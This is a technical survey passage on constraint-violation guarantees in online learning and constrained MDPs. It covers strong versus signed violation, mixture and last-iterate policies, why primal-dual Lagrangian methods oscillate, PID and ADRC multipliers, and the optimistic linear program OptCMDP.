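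Balasundaram, Mahendran and Vaze (2026), in *Breaking the O(√T) Cumulative Constraint Violation Barrier while Achieving O(√T) Static Regret*, showed that an algorithm published by Vaze and Sinha in 2025 has regret of order √K and strong violation of only order K^(1/3) when decisions have two dimensions. After each round, the algorithm takes a gradient step and projects the result onto the set of actions that all constraints so far allow. Their analysis disproved, for two dimensions, many researchers' belief that √K regret forces violation of order √K in the worst case once decisions have two or more dimensions.

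The proof is geometric. Whenever the learner violates a new constraint, that constraint has cut a piece off the allowed set. Let p be the distance from the learner's action to the remaining set, and w the width of the old set along the cut. The cut removes an area of at least p·w/2, because the triangle between the action and the cut lies in the old set but not in the new one. The cut also shortens the perimeter by at least √(p² + w²/4) − w/2.

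If w is smaller than p, the perimeter shrinks by more than p/2, so all such cuts together add at most a constant to the sum of p. If w is at least p, the lost area times the lost perimeter is at least p³/4. Since the set starts with finite area and perimeter, Hölder's inequality limits the sum of p over K rounds to order K^(1/3).

For other dimensions, Sarkar and Sinha proved in 2026 that the same algorithm has regret and strong violation of order √K, without the logarithm. Sarkar and Chakrabartty (2026), in *Nested Convex-Body Chasing for Online Optimization with Evolving Feasible Sets*, obtained these rates with a different algorithm and reduced the factor that depends on the dimension d from order d^(d/2) in earlier analyses to order √(d·log d). At d = 10, ignoring constants, the factor is roughly 5 instead of 100,000.

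Their learner maintains a point that satisfies every constraint seen so far and plays it one round late. The violation in a round is then at most a constant times the distance between the old point and the new one, so the violation is small when the points move little. For strongly convex losses, regret and violation are both of order log K. The method must solve a constrained optimisation problem exactly each time it computes a new minimiser, which may take a lot of computation.

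It is unknown how much further the violation could fall. In *Lower Bound on the Cumulative Constraint Violation for the OGD+Projection algorithm*, Balasundaram, Mahendran and Vaze (2026) constructed a d-dimensional problem on which Vaze and Sinha's algorithm has violation of at least order K^((d−1)/(2d)). In two dimensions this is K^(1/4), which rules out the constant bound they had conjectured a few months earlier. As d grows, the exponent approaches 1/2, so the √K upper bound is close to the best possible for this algorithm in high dimensions.

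A different algorithm might do better, because the best lower bound that Balasundaram and colleagues report for all algorithms combines regret of order √K with violation of order √d, which does not grow with K. They also describe a method by Sinha and Vaze that lowers violation to about K^(1−β) in exchange for regret of about K^β, for any β of at least 1/2, but its computation per round grows like K^d.

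### Noisy constraint values

All these rates apply when the learner sees the exact constraint after each round. Aggarwal proves that noise can make strong violation impossible to control. Suppose the learner picks a number x between 0 and 1 and earns x. In problem A, the limit is always x ≤ 0.5, but the learner's reading of x − 0.5 is off by +0.1 or −0.1 at random. In problem B, the readings are exact, but the limit switches at random between 0.4 and 0.6.

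The readings follow the same distribution in both problems, so no learner can tell the problems apart. In A, each round at x = 0.4 adds 0.1 to regret. In B, playing x = 0.5 exceeds the limit by 0.1 in half of the rounds. The best compromise, x ≈ 0.467, adds about 0.033 per round to regret in A and to strong violation in B, or about 333 over 10,000 rounds. For every learner, regret in A or strong violation in B must grow in proportion to K.

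Knowing the noise distribution helps only a little. With Gaussian noise of known variance, the larger of regret and strong violation still grows at least on the order of K·(log log K/log K)². Budget violation is easier to control, and Aggarwal gives an algorithm that keeps it to order √(K·log K) and regret to order √K.

The delivery robot also observes noisy costs, but it does not face this obstacle because v_k compares an expected cost with a fixed limit, so the learner can average out the noise across runs. This is why Efroni and colleagues' linear-programming algorithms can achieve strong violation of order √K from noisy observations. Problem B would also have no violation at x = 0.5 if we measured it against its average limit of 0.5.

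### Zero violation in every round

A learner that must never exceed its limit needs to know something about which actions are safe before it acts. The age-of-information algorithm mentioned above projects each decision onto the set of actions that are feasible in the current time slot, so it needs a model of that set in advance. Its running total of violations is then used only to check the result afterwards. The guarantee applies only to the system as modelled, so a wrong model could still lead to a missed deadline.

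Other methods start from an action that is safe by some margin and stay close enough to it that they cannot violate the constraints. *Safety in the Face of Adversity* (2025) achieves zero violation in every round when the constraints change slowly. For convex losses, its two algorithms have regret of order U^(1/3)·K^(2/3) and U^(1/7)·K^(6/7), where U measures how much the losses and constraints vary over time. These rates are not directly comparable with √K, because the benchmark is the best safe action in each round rather than a single fixed action.

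## Guarantees for the average policy and for the last policy

The measures above apply to the policies a learner plays while it learns. When learning ends, somebody has to choose a policy to keep using, and a bound on a sum over episodes does not identify one. Most theorems about primal-dual methods apply to an average of all the policies played, but several newer ones apply to the last policy.

### The mixture policy

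A mixture policy is a policy drawn at random from all those played, then followed for a whole episode. If each of the K policies has the same chance, the mixture's expected cost is the average of the individual expected costs, and therefore

violation of the mixture = (signed violation) / K

The same holds for its reward shortfall and the signed regret. If both signed sums are at most √K, the mixture exceeds the limit and falls short of the best reward by at most 1/√K each. The robot that alternates between reckless and cautious episodes has a perfect mixture, with an expected cost of 10 and reward of 6, the same as the even mix.

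*Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) raises two objections to mixtures. The first is that the operator must store every policy. If each policy is a neural network with a million four-byte weights, 100,000 policies take up 400 gigabytes. The second is that the constraint holds only in expectation over the draw, so the policy drawn may be far from safe. The alternating robot's mixture has an expected cost of 10, but each draw gives a policy with an expected cost of either 14 or 6. An operator who draws once and keeps only that policy to save memory has an even chance of permanently running the reckless one, with the cost of 14.

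### What one can average

A single policy can have the same expected reward and cost as the mixture, but finding it requires averaging the right quantity. That quantity is how often a policy visits each state-action pair, because reward and cost are linear in these frequencies. Let q(s, a) be the average frequency, over all K policies, of being in state s and taking action a at a given step. The single policy takes action a in state s with probability

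q(s, a) / Σ q(s, a′), where the sum runs over all actions a′

For the alternating robot, this is the even mix itself.

Averaging the action probabilities separately in each state gives a different policy, which may be unsafe even if all the original policies are safe. Suppose the robot first chooses between the lobby and the corridor. If it enters the lobby, it then chooses whether to move fast. A fast move in the lobby has cost 1, every other action has cost 0, and the limit is 0.1.

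| Policy | Chance of entering the lobby | Chance of moving fast once there | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Average of the probabilities | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Average of the visit frequencies | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 |

Policy B is safe only because it rarely enters the lobby. Averaging the probabilities combines A's tendency to go there with B's tendency to move fast there. The visit frequencies show how often the two occur together. The robot is in the lobby in half of all runs and moves fast there in 5% of all runs, so the correct probability of moving fast when in the lobby is 0.05/0.5 = 0.1.

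This calculation needs a table of states and a model of the environment. Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues note in *A Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Algorithm for Constrained MDPs with Uniform PAC Guarantees* (2024) that optimising over visit frequencies becomes impractical when there are many states, and that averaging policies is impractical in deep reinforcement learning, where a neural network represents the policy.

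Averaging the networks' weights is easy, but the resulting policy has no guarantee. For example, suppose the robot that chooses between fast and slow steps has a single weight w and takes a fast step with probability 1/(1 + e^(−w)). It used w = 6.9 in a third of its episodes and w = −1.1 in the rest, giving probabilities of 0.999 and 0.25. The average probability is 0.5, so the mixture of the two policies just meets the cost limit of 10. The average weight is about 1.57, which gives a probability of 0.83 and an expected cost of 12.6.

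A log-linear policy chooses each action with probability proportional to the exponential of a weighted sum of features. Tran, Huynh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs* that, in general, no single set of weights reproduces the average of several such policies.

### Convergence of the last iterate

An iterate is one of the successive policies that an algorithm produces. Müller and colleagues call a method last-iterate convergent if

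R(π*) − R(π_k) → 0 and [v_k]₊ → 0 as k → ∞

The definition concerns only performance, so a robot that switches forever between two equally good corridors still satisfies it. The definition also does not bound how long convergence takes. A learner whose violation in episode k is 1/ln(k + 1) converges, but after a million episodes it still exceeds the constraint limit by 0.07.

Researchers disagree about which algorithms have last-iterate convergence, partly because they use the term in two senses. Müller and colleagues set the step size and the regularisation (extra terms that damp the updates) according to the planned number of episodes, K. A longer planned run ends with a better policy, and they call this last-iterate convergence. But their theorem does not guarantee that a run continued beyond K episodes with the same settings would keep improving. Kitamura and colleagues require convergence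 within one unending run, and their comparison of algorithms lists Müller and colleagues' method as not convergent. *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (Zuo, Wang and He, 2026) lists it as convergent.

Averaging curves over several runs can also mask fluctuations and so hide a failure to converge. For this reason, Tran and colleagues show a single run of each method. If one alternating robot starts with a reckless episode and another with a cautious one, their average violation is 0 in every episode because the errors cancel across runs instead of across episodes.

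### Which guarantee implies which

The table shows what follows from four kinds of theorem when K is large. "Good" means nearly safe and nearly optimal.

| What the theorem bounds | Good mixture | Sublinear strong violation | Good final policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed regret and signed violation, both sublinear | yes | no | no |
| Strong regret and strong violation, both sublinear | yes | yes | no |
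| Errors of every policy, shrinking to zero | yes | yes | yes |
| Errors of the final policy only | no | no | yes |

The alternating robot accounts for both failures in the first row because half its episodes are unsafe and its final policy is reckless whenever K is odd.

Convergence makes strong violation sublinear because, for any ε > 0, only finitely many episodes can then exceed the limit by ε or more. If N_ε is their number, the earlier inequality

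strong violation ≤ ε·K + H·N_ε

leaves an average close to ε per episode for large K, and ε can be as small as one likes.

A rate for every episode gives a more useful bound. If [v_k]₊ ≤ C·k^(−a) for all k, with a between 0 and 1, then adding up gives

strong violation ≤ C·K^(1−a) / (1 − a)

With a = 1/2, the total violation is at most 2C·√K. Without a convergence rate, the total can be almost as large as K. The learner with violation 1/ln(k + 1) accumulates a total violation of about 79,000 over a million episodes.

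Kitamura and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by counting the episodes with large errors. Their criterion, Uniform-PAC ("probably approximately correct"), requires that with high probability, and for every ε at once, the number of episodes with an error above ε stays below a polynomial in 1/ε, even if the learner runs forever. The errors must then converge to zero, because only finitely many exceed any given ε. If the count is at most C/ε^α for some α > 1, the n-th largest violation is at most (C/n)^(1/α), and summing over n gives a strong violation of order K^(1−1/α). Their algorithm has α = 7, which gives K^(6/7), ignoring logarithmic factors. The bound on the count doesn't restrict when the bad episodes occur, so by itself it can't certify the policy of any particular episode.

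### Bounds on the final policy alone

Some last-iterate theorems guarantee much less than convergence. Tran and colleagues choose a target error ε, tune the algorithm's parameters to it, and bound the error of the returned policy π_K. A learner that was reckless for 999 episodes and played the even mix in the thousandth would satisfy such a bound with zero error. Its strong violation would be 3,996, and the mixture of its 1,000 policies would exceed the limit by almost 4.

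Tran and colleagues acknowledge that their result concerns the returned policy, whereas the theorem of Müller and colleagues also controls the sum of positive parts. They add that a guarantee for all sufficiently late policies would imply a bound on strong regret. For that bound to be sublinear, the target ε has to shrink as the planned run gets longer, because the term ε·K above grows linearly in K when ε is fixed. If the guarantee starts after about 1/ε⁴ episodes, setting ε = K^(−1/5) makes both 1/ε⁴ and ε·K of order K^(4/5).

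Zuo and colleagues prove one theorem of each type, with different parameters. In their last-iterate theorem, the step size and regularisation are constants set according to ε, while in their theorem on strong regret and strong violation both shrink from episode to episode, so the two theorems do not directly combine into a guarantee for one run. However, the proof of the strong bounds also shows that the reward shortfall in episode k is at most of order k^(−1/6), up to logarithms. This bound applies to the latest policy, and by the formula for rates it sums to K^(5/6), the strong regret they report.

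### Strong bounds without convergence

Suppose a robot plays the even mix except in episodes whose number is a perfect square (1, 4, 9, 16 and so on), when it moves fast slightly too often and exceeds its limit by 1. About √K of the first K episodes are perfect squares, so its strong violation is about √K. Its strong regret is 0, because the even mix is optimal and the unsafe episodes earn more than any safe policy. But its policy never converges, because it keeps returning to the unsafe policy. If the run lasts exactly one million episodes, the final policy exceeds the limit by 1, since 1,000,000 is the square of 1,000.

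Real algorithms can behave like this. Kitamura and colleagues, citing a 2017 paper by Dann and co-authors, note that even a learner with optimal regret may make infinitely many mistakes of any size. They attribute the risk to the confidence bonus, which usually contains the logarithm of the number of episodes. In a long run, the bonus for an untried action can grow until the learner tries that action again. The learner therefore keeps retrying every action, including the unsafe ones, at longer and longer intervals.

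Strong bounds do give a guarantee for a policy chosen at random. Suppose the operator picks one of the K episodes at random before learning starts and saves only that episode's policy. If the strong violation is V, at most V/ε episodes can be unsafe by ε or more, so the saved policy is that unsafe with probability at most V/(ε·K). A bound on strong regret limits the risk of a poor reward in the same way.

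This largely answers both of Lu and colleagues' objections to mixtures. The operator stores one policy, and the guarantee applies to that policy rather than to an average of safe and unsafe ones. A signed bound does not provide this guarantee, because the same procedure gives the alternating robot's operator a reckless policy half the time.

### The label "average-iterate"

Zuo and colleagues use the term "average-iterate convergence" for methods whose strong regret and strong violation are of order √K, including the one by Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues. They write that methods with tighter regret bounds often give up last-iterate convergence by "applying only to averaged policies", and warn that average convergence may hide safety risks in the final policy.

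The robot that errs on perfect squares shows that the warning is justified, but the label is misleading because it groups these methods with algorithms that have only signed bounds. Strong bounds rule out persistent oscillation. If the strong violation over a million episodes is 1,000, at most 250 episodes can exceed the limit by 4. The lack of a last-iterate theorem also doesn't show that a method's final policies are bad, since they may well converge without anyone having proved it.

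The last-iterate guarantee is also less accurate. Tran and colleagues compare algorithms that explore an unknown environment with a finite table of states. The best of these need on the order of 1/ε⁶ episodes to guarantee a final policy with error ε, so a million episodes guarantee an error of about 0.1, ignoring constants. If the strong violation over the same million episodes is √K, a policy saved from a random episode exceeds the limit by less than 0.1 with probability at least 99%, and by less than 0.01 with probability at least 90%. An operator who can accept a small risk of drawing a worse policy may prefer the guarantee for the random policy.

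### Is the last policy the right target?

In September 2026, Tran and colleagues called last-iterate convergence the "natural theoretical objective", because an operator ultimately deploys one policy, not an average of many. Lu and colleagues made a similar argument in October. One of Tran and colleagues' examples is fine-tuning a language model to be helpful while limiting harmful responses. Users deal with the finished model, so its behavior after release matters more than harmful responses seen only during training.

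Deployment can also last much longer than learning. If an operator freezes the final policy of the perfect-squares robot after a million episodes and runs it for another million, the total excess in deployment is 1,000,000, a thousand times the excess during learning.

Researchers who study safety during learning disagree that only the deployed policy matters. Müller and colleagues consider learners without a simulator, such as a drone that should stay within a marked track in every episode while still learning to fly. Zuo and colleagues, who want both kinds of guarantee, give two examples of harm that a good final policy cannot undo. Repeated violations in power grids add up to mechanical or thermal stress, and a few severe violations in automated anaesthesia may do irreversible harm.

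The disagreement is mostly about where learning takes place. Lu and colleagues measure progress in evaluations of the policy gradient, the direction in which a small change to the policy improves it fastest, and their algorithm uses the exact value of each policy. Its unsafe intermediate policies can stay inside a computation, in which case only the result matters. That argument is weaker for Tran and colleagues, whose learner explores by acting, so its early policies affect the environment and a theorem about π_K does not limit the damage. The same is true of the delivery robot, because every policy it plays is deployed.

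## Why standard primal-dual methods oscillate

The earlier dual rule switched between a reckless and a cautious policy because it always played the best policy for the current multiplier. The standard primal-dual method changes the policy only slightly in each episode, but it still circles around a safe mixture of the two policies without settling on it. This happens even when the learner knows every reward and cost exactly.

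### The standard updates

Müller and colleagues write the standard method as a pair of formulas. Let Q_k(s, a) be the expected reward minus λ_k times the expected cost, from the current step to the end of the episode, if the learner takes action a in state s and then follows π_k. The new policy is

π_{k+1}(a|s) ∝ π_k(a|s)·exp(η·Q_k(s, a))

The symbol ∝ means that the learner rescales these numbers to add up to 1. This exponential-weights update makes actions with a high Q more likely without ever dropping the others completely. The learner updates the multiplier with the same gradient step as before, to λ_k + η·v_k, and keeps it between 0 and a cap, λ_max. Both updates use the policy and multiplier of episode k, so they are simultaneous.

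The smallest problem that shows the oscillation has one step per episode and two actions, A and B. Action A has reward 1 and cost 1, action B has reward 0 and cost 0, and the cost limit is 1/2. If p is the probability of choosing A, the expected reward and cost are both p, and the violation is p − 1/2. The best safe policy is p = 1/2, and the best multiplier is λ* = 1, the value at which A's weighted cost cancels its reward.

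It helps to describe the policy by its log-odds, y = ln(p/(1 − p)), which is 0 at p = 1/2. The exponential-weights update multiplies the odds of A by exp(η(1 − λ)), so the method becomes

y_{k+1} = y_k + η(1 − λ_k)

λ_{k+1} = λ_k + η(p_k − 1/2)

For very small η, these steps approximate the continuous motion y′ = 1 − λ, λ′ = p − 1/2, where one unit of time corresponds to 1/η episodes.

### A cycle around the optimum

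Suppose the learner starts with the right price, λ = 1, but chooses A too often, with p = 0.8.

| Time | p | λ | Violation | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 1 | +0.3 | The excess raises the price |
| 3.3 | 0.5 | 1.67 | 0 | The policy is right, but the high price pushes p down further |
| 6.6 | 0.2 | 1 | −0.3 | The unused allowance lowers the price |
| 10.0 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0 | The policy is right again, but A is now too cheap |
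| 13.3 | 0.8 | 1 | +0.3 | The cycle starts again |

The multiplier adds up past violations, so it is highest just as a violation ends. By then, the policy's updates are already carrying it further into the feasible region.

The cycle repeats exactly because the motion conserves the quantity

E = (λ − 1)²/2 + ln(1 + e^y) − y/2

The derivative of ln(1 + e^y) with respect to y is p, so E changes over time at the rate

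(λ − 1)·λ′ + (p − 1/2)·y′ = (λ − 1)(p − 1/2) + (p − 1/2)(1 − λ) = 0

The part of E that depends on the policy is −½·ln(p(1 − p)), so E starts at −½·ln(0.16) ≈ 0.916. Its minimum, ln 2 ≈ 0.693, occurs at the optimum, which the learner can never reach because E stays constant. Whenever λ returns to 1, p(1 − p) must again be 0.16, so p is either 0.8 or 0.2. When p = 1/2, the price λ must differ from 1 by √(2 × 0.223) ≈ 0.67.

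Over a full cycle, λ returns to its starting value. Since λ′ is the violation, the signed violation over the cycle is zero, and so is the signed regret. The average of p is exactly 1/2, so the mixture policy is optimal. But λ rises from 0.33 to 1.67 during the unsafe half of the cycle, so the positive violations add up to about 1.34 per cycle. Dividing by the cycle length of 13.3 gives a mean excess of 0.10, a fifth of the cost allowance.

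### Discrete steps spiral outwards

An actual learner takes steps of finite size, which makes the oscillation slightly worse. The points with equal E form closed curves around the optimum, and each simultaneous step moves along the tangent to the current curve. Because E is strictly convex, the tangent lies outside the curve except where they touch, so every step ends on a larger curve. With η = 0.1, for example, the first step from p = 0.8 and λ = 1 leaves p unchanged and raises λ to 1.03, which increases E by 0.03²/2 = 0.00045.

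The bounds on the multiplier eventually stop the growth. In this problem the Slater gap is 1/2, so the bound H/ρ allows λ_max = 2. With η held at 0.1, the spiral reaches a bound within a few hundred episodes. λ stays at 2 until p falls to 1/2, and then it starts to decrease. The learner then follows the curve that just touches λ = 0 and λ = 2. On this curve p swings between about 0.10 and 0.90, and the mean excess is 0.14.

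If the learner updates the policy first and then uses the new policy to update the multiplier, the systematic outward drift disappears but the cycle remains. Away from the bounds, each of these alternating updates preserves areas in the plane of y and λ, so a region of starting points cannot shrink towards the optimum.

### What the step sizes change

A smaller step size η slows the motion but doesn't change its path. A cycle takes about 13.3/η episodes, which is 133 episodes at η = 0.1 and 1,330 at η = 0.01. The learner is unsafe in half of the episodes in either case, but each unsafe stretch lasts ten times as long at the smaller step size.

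A smaller η reduces the outward drift. Each step increases the height of E above its minimum by at most a fraction η²/4, so with the usual choice of η = 1/√K, this height grows by at most 28% over K episodes. The learner then never reaches the bounds on λ, and its signed violation is the change in λ divided by η.

| Episodes K | Step η | Episodes per cycle | Signed violation, at most | Strong violation |
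|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1,330 | 76 | a little over 1,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 13,300 | 760 | a little over 100,000 |

The signed violation grows like √K, as the standard theorems promise, while the strong violation grows in proportion to K.

The ratio of the policy's step size, η_π, to the multiplier's, η_λ, matters more than their overall scale. Learners often start with λ = 0 and equal probabilities, and from there the extremes of p satisfy 4p(1 − p) = exp(−η_π/η_λ).

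| Multiplier step compared with policy step | Range of p | Mean excess |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times smaller | 0.00001 to 0.99999 | 0.23 |
| Equal | 0.10 to 0.90 | 0.14 |
| Ten times larger | 0.35 to 0.65 | 0.05 |

With a slow multiplier, the policy has time to move almost completely to one arm before the multiplier changes, so the method behaves like the dual rule. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also warns that a policy violates its constraints when the multiplier reacts too slowly. Yet *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) points out that convergence proofs for such methods have relied on a multiplier that changes more slowly than the policy.

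In this example, making the multiplier faster relative to the policy as K grows would make the strong violation sublinear. But the policy would also adapt more slowly, which hurts performance if it starts far from the optimum. The calculation also covers only one problem, with known costs.

### What the example proves

The strong violation grows linearly in the two-armed problem, so these updates with equal steps of 1/√K cannot guarantee sublinear strong violation in every constrained MDP. This agrees with Müller and colleagues, who attribute the cancellation to oscillations of the method itself.

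A counterexample to a general theorem doesn't show that the method oscillates on every problem. A learner that started at p = 1/2 and λ = 1 would stay there. Experiments, such as the 2024 simulations by Müller and colleagues, are needed to find out how common and how large the oscillations are on other problems.

The example suggests that the cycle requires one action with a higher reward but a cost above the limit, and another with a lower reward but a cost within it. Only then does a larger multiplier reverse the policy's direction. If A had the higher reward and the lower cost, the reward and the cost penalty would both favour A, and p would rise steadily towards 1. If the cost limit were 1.5, A would be safe, the multiplier would fall to 0, and p would again approach 1.

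Conflict alone is not enough, since curvature can damp the motion. Stooke and colleagues build on a 1988 analysis by Platt and Barr of gradient methods that minimise a function f subject to g = 0. The parameters of such a method move like a weight on a spring, with friction given by the matrix

∇²f + λ·∇²g

where ∇² denotes second derivatives, which measure curvature. If this matrix is positive definite, meaning that there is friction in every direction, the method converges, although it may oscillate on the way. In the two-armed problem, reward and cost are both linear in p, so their second derivatives are zero and there is no friction at all. Reward and cost in any finite constrained MDP are likewise linear in the visit frequencies. A neural network's parameters enter nonlinearly, but nothing guarantees that the resulting curvature has the right sign.

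### Oscillation in experiments

Lu and colleagues ran a standard primal-dual method, published by Ding and co-authors in 2020, on nearly the same problem. The two arms have rewards 1 and 0, and the constraint requires choosing the second arm with probability at least 0.7. Written as a cost constraint, this is the example above with a limit of 0.3. They ran the method for 1,000 iterations with a policy step of 2·ln 2 ≈ 1.39 and a multiplier step of 2/√1000 ≈ 0.063. The standard method's reward shortfall and violation kept oscillating, while those of Lu and colleagues' regularised method went to zero.

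The equations predict the oscillation. Close to the optimum, a cycle with these step sizes takes 2π/√(1.39 × 0.063 × 0.3 × 0.7) ≈ 46 iterations, so the run can include about 20 small cycles, or fewer large ones. Both methods had access to exact values, so estimation error cannot be the cause. But the methods also used different step sizes, and the published curves come without violation totals, so the comparison doesn't measure how much of the improvement is due to regularisation.

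Stooke and colleagues documented the same behaviour in deep reinforcement learning six years earlier. They used Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which robots must reach goals or press buttons while avoiding hazards. The hazards often lie on the way to the goal, so reward and cost conflict. With a standard multiplier, the cost oscillated or overshot the limit and settled slowly in most environments. The multiplier lagged the cost by a quarter of a cycle, as in the two-armed example.

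They also varied the multiplier's step size over several orders of magnitude. On a task with a cost limit of 50, larger steps made the oscillations smaller and faster until they disappeared, but the final reward also fell. By then the multiplier was jumping between its extremes from one update to the next, which left the robot little chance to learn the task.

### PID multipliers

Engineers know the quarter-cycle delay from integral control, in which a controller reacts to the accumulated error, as a thermostat would if it responded only to the sum of all past deviations from the target temperature. The usual remedy is PID control, which adds a proportional term for the current error and a derivative term for its rate of change. Stooke and colleagues applied this to the multiplier. With weights w_P, w_I and w_D, their rule is

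I_k = [I_{k−1} + v_k]₊

λ_k = [w_P·v_k + w_I·I_k + w_D·[C(π_k) − C(π_{k−1})]₊]₊

Setting w_P and w_D to zero recovers the standard multiplier, with w_I as its step size. The proportional term raises the multiplier as soon as a violation occurs and stops contributing as soon as the violation ends. The derivative term raises the multiplier while cost is increasing, even below the limit, and has no effect when cost falls.

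In the two-armed problem the proportional term supplies the missing friction. If the policy responds to λ + w_P·(p − 1/2) instead of λ, the rate of change of E in the continuous motion is

−w_P·(p − 1/2)²

This is negative whenever p differs from 1/2, so the learner spirals inwards.

In simulations, Stooke and colleagues measured success by the strong violation, summed over learning iterations. In four Safety Gym environments, with four runs per setting, a proportional term lowered this sum for all but the largest integral weights and allowed combinations of high reward and low violation that the standard multiplier did not reach. On a button-pressing task with a limit of 200, adding the derivative term removed the initial overshoot. Stooke and colleagues left a rigorous analysis of the new terms to later work and proved no bound on the summed violation.

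### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Later authors treat the oscillation as an established problem. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the instability widely recognised even for methods with a single multiplier, and *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes oscillation near the constraint boundary as common. Systematic measurements are rarer. In *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) note that automatic multiplier updates are standard practice despite limited empirical evidence about them.

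Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report the most detailed figures in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*. They trained three simulated robots on four tasks each, with four learning algorithms, five random seeds and a cost limit of 25. They compared the standard and PID multipliers with their own rule, which is based on active disturbance rejection control (ADRC). The rule estimates the drift in cost that the multiplier has to counteract, and it gradually lowers the target cost to the limit instead of setting it at the limit from the start.

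The table shows their results for a race car that drives in circles, trained with the algorithms DDPG and TD3. All figures are averages over training.

| Algorithm and multiplier | Average cost | Episodes above the limit | Average excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG, standard | 25.03 | 50.5% | 7.87 |
| DDPG, PID | 27.09 | 46.2% | 7.94 |
| DDPG, ADRC | 24.51 | 50.9% | 5.00 |
| TD3, standard | 24.95 | 49.4% | 8.22 |
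| TD3, PID | 27.76 | 48.7% | 8.57 |
| TD3, ADRC | 24.21 | 42.1% | 4.56 |

With the standard multiplier, the average cost is within 0.05 of the limit for both algorithms, so a signed total would show almost perfect compliance, even though about half of all episodes were above the limit. Zhang and colleagues define the excess as an average over only the episodes above the limit, but their numbers fit an average over all episodes. On another task, for instance, the average cost is 18.4 above the limit, while an excess of 21.5 in 68% of episodes could account for at most 14.7 of that.

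These rows resemble the alternating robot's, but they don't prove that the policies alternated. Zhang and colleagues recorded the cost of each episode, whereas v_k uses the expected cost. A fixed policy whose expected cost is exactly at the limit also exceeds it in many episodes. For example, the even-mix robot, whose v_k is always 0, makes more than 10 close passes in about 41% of its runs. The comparison between multipliers is more informative. For DDPG, the ADRC rule cut the excess by more than a third while leaving the average cost and the share of episodes above the limit almost unchanged. Chance alone is therefore unlikely to explain the larger swings under the standard rule.

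Only some of the 12 combinations of robot and task showed near-perfect cancellation. With the algorithm PPO and a standard multiplier, a car that had to press buttons had an average cost of 84, so far above the limit that the violation would be visible even in a signed total. A four-legged robot on the same task had an average cost of about 6 and almost never exceeded the limit.

The PID multiplier did not help consistently either. It made no real difference to the excess in the table, and when PPO trained the race car to push a box, the share of episodes above the limit was 71% with PID and 58% without it. The standard deviations across seeds were above 20 percentage points, so this difference may be noise. Zhang and colleagues blame the inconsistent results on PID's sensitivity to its weights, and *CSPO* (2026) also mentions the extra parameters to tune as a drawback.

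Zhang and colleagues bound the long-run average of the positive part of the violation under their own rule, but only in a simplified model of how cost responds to the multiplier. The bound is a constant that depends on how fast the disturbance changes, so even in that model the strong violation may grow in proportion to the length of training.

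## Methods that reach strong bounds of square-root order

The standard primal-dual method oscillates even when the learner knows every reward and cost, so more data cannot stop it. Let C̃_k(π) be the expected cost of policy π according to the learner's model in episode k. Adding and subtracting this estimate splits the violation into two parts:

v_k = [C(π_k) − C̃_k(π_k)] + [C̃_k(π_k) − b]

The first bracket is the estimation error, which tends to shrink as the learner collects data. Müller and colleagues (2023) call the second bracket the optimisation error, the amount by which the policy would break the limit even if the model were correct. The robot that switched between reckless and cautious episodes under the dual rule had a perfect model, so all of its violation was optimisation error.

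Suppose an algorithm only plays policies that meet the limit in its own model. The second bracket is then at most zero, and

[v_k]₊ ≤ |C(π_k) − C̃_k(π_k)|

The right-hand side is never negative, so no terms cancel when we sum over episodes. Any bound on the total estimation error is also a bound on strong violation.

### The optimistic linear program

Efroni and colleagues apply this idea in an algorithm called OptCMDP. Before each episode, it computes the optimistic estimates described earlier, with high rewards and low costs, and a confidence interval for every transition probability. It then chooses a policy and a set of transition probabilities together to maximise the estimated reward R̃_k, while keeping the estimated cost at or below b and the probabilities within their intervals.

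With high probability, the true transition probabilities lie within the intervals too. The best safe policy π*, combined with the true probabilities, is then one of the available choices. So the problem always has a solution, and the estimated reward of that solution is at least R(π*). This gives two inequalities for every episode:

v_k ≤ C(π_k) − C̃_k(π_k)

R(π*) − R(π_k) ≤ R̃_k(π_k) − R(π_k)

If the model were exact, both right-hand sides would be zero and the robot would play the even mix from the first episode. Under the dual rule, it never played that mix.

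Why do the estimation errors add up to only √K? Suppose for a moment that only the costs are uncertain. The error in an episode is then at most about twice the sum of the bonuses for the state-action pairs that the policy visits. As before, the bonuses from N visits to the same pair add up to at most about 2√N. There are S·A·H combinations of state, action and step, and together they receive H·K visits. The sum of square roots is largest when the visits are spread evenly, which gives

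2·√(SAH · HK) = 2H·√(SAK)

A learner cannot keep playing policies with large errors, because an error is large only if the policy often visits pairs with little data, and every visit adds data. The learner's actual visits are random, whereas v_k concerns expected visits. Stradi and colleagues bound the difference by H·√(2K·ln(1/δ)), which is also of order √K. Uncertain transition probabilities add a larger term that grows at the same rate.

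OptCMDP therefore has strong regret and strong violation of order √K after every episode up to K. Its only assumption about the constraints is that some safe policy exists, so it needs no Slater gap, and ρ does not appear in its bounds.

The drawback is the computation. Cost is linear in the visit frequencies, but these depend on the transition probabilities. If both the frequencies and the probabilities are unknown, the problem contains products of unknowns and is no longer linear. Efroni and colleagues restore linearity with a new variable, z(s, a, s′), which is how often the learner takes action a in state s and arrives in s′. An upper confidence limit u on the probability of this transition then becomes

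z(s, a, s′) ≤ u · Σ z(s, a, y), where the sum runs over all states y

The program has on the order of S²AH variables and as many constraints, and the learner has to solve a new one before every episode. With 4 actions and 20 steps, the program has about 200,000 variables for 50 states and 20 million for 500 states.

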